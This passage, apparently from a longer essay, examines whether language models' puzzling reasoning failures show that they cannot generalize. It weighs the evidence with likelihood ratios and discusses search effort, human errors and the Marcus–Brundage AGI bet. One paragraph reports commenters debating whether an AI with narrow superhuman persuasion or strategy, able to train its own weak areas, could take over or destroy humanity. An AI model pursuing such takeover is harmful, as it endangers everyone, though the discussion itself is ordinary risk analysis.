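After GPT-5 came out, a commenter found that it still lost at tic-tac-toe to the usual strategy, but that its thinking version blocked the strategy and won. The thinking version also won on a 4-by-4-by-4 board, a variant it had probably practiced much less, though the commenter admitted playing imperfectly. There were new failures too. In chess, o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. These are single games or single answers, so they are weak evidence about success rates. Nobody seems to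 have published a rerun of Sotala's whole list on the models of late 2026.

### What would change the skeptic's mind?

Sotala thought that making models larger no longer improved their generalization much, and cited the disappointing GPT-4.5. He said he would take the idea that scaling could lead to AGI more seriously if scaling began to help as much as it used to.

Sotala was also about 70 percent confident that reasoning models wouldn't change this. A commenter replied that long reasoning training was the only plausible source of feedback on such mistakes, and that developers had not yet taken it very far. When Sotala tried to imagine how reasoning could help, he realized that a model could learn to ask itself general questions, such as whether anything it had written contradicted an earlier statement. He lowered his confidence to 30 percent at most and edited the post.

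That edit weakens the argument more than any of the puzzle results do. If longer reasoning can probably teach models to catch these mistakes, the failures are no longer clear evidence that a breakthrough is missing. Sotala still thought AGI would need a few other abilities. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a post from October 2025, cites the failures on his list as a sign that people have a distinct ability that models seem to lack.

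His prediction of continued puzzling failures is very hard to refute because it doesn't specify a number of failures, a date or a list of important tasks, and outsiders can't check what a model has practiced. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, has a similar problem. They say that AGI has always meant flexible competence on new tasks, so even high benchmark scores and solutions to open mathematical problems don't establish it. By that definition, new tasks are the right evidence, but someone still has to specify which tasks and how high a score.

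Some people with views like Sotala's have changed their minds. In 2023, Jessica Taylor considered a prompt asking for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She predicted that models might solve that exact prompt by 2025, but probably not every similar prompt that people find easy. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, she later judged this prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. This was her own judgment, and there was no published set of similar prompts.

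*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* raised the possibility that LLMs are fundamentally incapable of fully general reasoning. Four months later, its author added a note that o1-preview's results should move people significantly toward the opposite view. Those results included the disguised Blocksworld problems, which made them a much better reason to reconsider than a solved example would have been. In a comment on Sotala's post, the same author recommended tests that generate new questions at random, because fixed tests leak into training data.

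### What each finding is worth

A small calculation can show how much more informative some findings are than others. Suppose that one of two things is true. Either models can't generalize, and developers fix their failures one at a time, or the models' error rate keeps falling even on questions they have never seen. A finding helps to decide between these only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives

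new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measurements. The last column starts from a 50 percent chance that the error rate keeps falling.

| Finding | Probability if the error rate keeps falling | Probability if models can't generalize | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the error rate keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published item now passes | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
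| Someone among millions of users finds a new failure | 99.995% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| The error rate on unpublished variants drops from 40% to 3% | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

A later model will probably pass a published item in either case, because contamination or a patch would be enough.

A failure on a new variant is no more informative than the original failure. Suppose a much improved model gives an absurd answer to one in 100,000 questions on average. If people ask it a million questions, the chance of at least one absurd answer is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent.

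A drop in the error rate from 40 to 3 percent is different, because a model that can't generalize should do about as badly on new variants as on earlier ones. The table still includes a 1 percent chance of such a drop, in case the testers accidentally made the later variants easier. Luck is not a plausible cause if the test is large enough, such as one with 200 variants, where errors would fall from 80 to six. Testers need many variants because in the Alice in Wonderland study, the same model could be almost always right on one variant and almost always wrong on another.

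The same test can also support the skeptic's view. Suppose the error rate stayed near 40 percent, and that this result had a 70 percent chance if models can't generalize and a 10 percent chance if errors keep falling. The chance that errors keep falling would then drop from 50 to 12.5 percent. Failures on new variants therefore count for more than failures on published items if testers measure how often they happen, but a single new failure counts for almost nothing.

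Sotala has a good objection to the third row. Developers can train a model on a known kind of puzzle, and it would then do well on unpublished variants without becoming better at unfamiliar tasks. If this raised the 1 percent in the table to 20 percent, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5 and the new chance would be 60 percent. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) considers the rise in SimpleBench scores notable but adds the same caveat.

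A fair test of Sotala's view would keep both the questions and the kinds of task secret. It would also need many kinds of task, because he predicts failures somewhere, not on any particular task.

Real results include error rates close to those in the example, but they come from different tests. OpenAI's o3 failed 40 percent of the altered puzzles in Phantom Recall, and the best models of late 2026 got 2 to 4 percent of single answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam. Nobody gave the same questions to both generations of models, so this isn't a measured drop. The closest thing to a measured drop comes from newly generated planning problems with random names, where the error rate fell from 100 percent for GPT-4.1 to 36 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But planning with disguised names was already a well-known kind of test.

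### Searching until something fails

The second row of the table assumes millions of users, but one determined skeptic can have the same effect. If a model fails a fraction e of questions, the chance of finding at least one failure in N attempts is

1 − (1 − e)^N

If a model fails a fraction e of questions, a skeptic needs about 3/e attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. That is about 100 attempts if the model fails 3 percent of questions, 3,000 if it fails one in 1,000, and 300,000 if it fails one in 100,000. With enough attempts, the skeptic can keep finding failures even as the model becomes thousands of times more reliable.

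Reporting the number of attempts fixes this. Suppose a skeptic needed ten attempts to find a failure in 2024 and 3,000 to find a similar one in 2026. Both searches found a failure, but the increase in attempts would be good evidence of improvement.

Another way is to fix the questions beforehand. Sotala quotes someone who wrote ten private logic puzzles about two years earlier and planned to "freak out" when language models solved them. DeepSeek solved two and o3-mini solved three. Ten puzzles are too few to give a precise error rate, but with a fixed set, the puzzles that models solve can't be swapped for harder ones. A rise to nine or ten would have been a real change.

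The objection applies less to some of Sotala's evidence, because he came across many of the failures while coaching or writing fiction, not by looking for them. But he didn't record how often the models did the same things correctly, so we can't tell from his examples how common the failures were.

Defenders can also search for the results they want. Someone who repeats a prompt until the model gets it right, then posts only that answer, has shown that the model can succeed but not how likely it is to. A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that past predictions about the limits of language models have a very poor record. The reply was that people have also claimed with each new model that it had finally stopped relying on templates as its predecessors did, and that they were wrong each time. Both could be right, because the two sides had not agreed on what to count.

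### People fail altered puzzles too

Several commenters objected that people are also bad at generalizing. One wrote that when psychologists teach undergraduates a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the students often seem not to apply what they learned. Another said that nearly all students fail to use school knowledge in a new domain without very explicit prompting. Someone replied that this may show only that schools teach badly.

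The skeptics' better reply is that people make a different kind of error, or at least handle their errors differently. One commenter tried the sliding puzzle using only text, without drawing the moves or copying earlier positions. The commenter forgot a move, misplaced a piece in a diagram and confused the current position with the target, but noticed each mistake and went back. The commenter eventually found a correct 15-move solution and was 80 percent confident it was right. Claude also checked its work, but it missed that pieces had disappeared from the board.

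Sotala gives a human parallel. During a power cut, he once decided to just play a video game, then realized the problem partway through the thought. People also fall back on stock patterns, but they often catch themselves.

One careful volunteer is not a fair sample, though, and another commenter noted that people have an unfair advantage because they see the puzzle in two dimensions, while a language model receives it as a single line of tokens. Newer reasoning models also correct themselves much more than the models of early 2025. On the CORE-100 questions, the best model did as well as the human raters. The claim that people's errors differ in kind from models' errors is plausible for the models Sotala tested, but it needs new measurements for those of late 2026.

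One commenter said their own research shows that different models make more similar mistakes as they improve. If so, a second model is a poor check on the first, whereas people often notice each other's mistakes. The commenter was more hopeful, concluding that the failures models share will disappear together.

### Rare failures and unsupervised work

A system can fail at easy things and still do very hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved Donald Knuth's open problem. Fu used the same model for everyday work and within a week noticed one or two serious, recurring reasoning errors that Fu says a good high school student would have spotted at once (*Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*). Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still treats whether models reason as an open question, although a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous research problem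 in one attempt in May 2026.

Basic errors thus don't limit the best work a model can do, and they don't make the model harmless. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that an AI could make elementary mistakes in unfamiliar domains and still be superhumanly persuasive or strategic in those it had practiced. Such a system might also identify its own weak areas and build training exercises for them. Another participant doubted that narrow skill would be enough to take over the world, since a conflict with people would quickly put the system in a situation unlike any it had seen, but accepted that it could fail in a way that destroyed humanity along with itself.

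The skeptics have a stronger case about unsupervised work. A mathematician can check a proof, so a model that needs 20 attempts to find one is still very useful. But a model that processes 200 invoices a day and gets 3 percent of them wrong makes six mistakes a day. If those mistakes look like its correct answers and nobody can predict where they will occur, someone has to check all 200 invoices to find them. Fu had built separate agents to verify the model's work and still had to deal with the recurring errors.

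This distinction also affects predictions about jobs. In AI as Normal Technology's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the leader of a Princeton University team that evaluates AI agents complained that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. The team therefore studies what else matters when companies put agents to work, such as a low but unpredictable error rate.

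### Bets made in advance

If two sides agree on the tasks before anyone runs the test, neither can search for a convenient result afterward. Such agreements are rare, partly because people who make bold forecasts often won't bet on them. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes offering Musk a bet, whose stake an investor then offered to raise to $10 million. Musk never responded, according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In August 2026 Musk moved his target, as skeptics also do, predicting that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and he ignored another offer from Marcus.

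Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, and their bet of December 30, 2024 is the most detailed test that a leading skeptic has accepted. Marcus and Brundage say that four of its ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four would challenge the most proficient people. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
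| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert user |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robot hardware. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems don't count. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. After mathematicians discussed the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on mathematics already available in computer-checkable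 form. The AI must convert all 20 papers into that form correctly.

Brundage needs AI to do eight of the tasks to win the bet, and only six are below the top level, so it must do at least two of the four hardest. If it did all the ordinary and expert tasks plus the proofs, he would still lose. A commenter told Marcus that the terms favored him, because the prize-level tasks demand more than most people mean by AGI.

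A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that models can't generalize. The individual results will be more informative, because new films, novels and video games are unfamiliar material that ordinary adults handle easily. Failure on those at the end of 2027 would support Sotala's view much more than failure to write Oscar-level screenplays. The terms also don't specify how many attempts a system gets. Words such as "reliably" suggest that one success isn't enough, but the judges will have to decide how much consistency to require.

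In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That forecast is too old to show what forecasters expect now. The page also listed a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, so forecasters expected AI to do some of the tasks, but not eight by the deadline.

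Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* counts this as correct and credits AI with perhaps one task, reading comprehension. On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero," and his estimate for GPT-6 Astra later that month was only slightly higher. Marcus is a party to the bet, and neither Brundage nor the judges seem to have published a count. The judges may not decide until months after the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result will determine only who chooses the charities.
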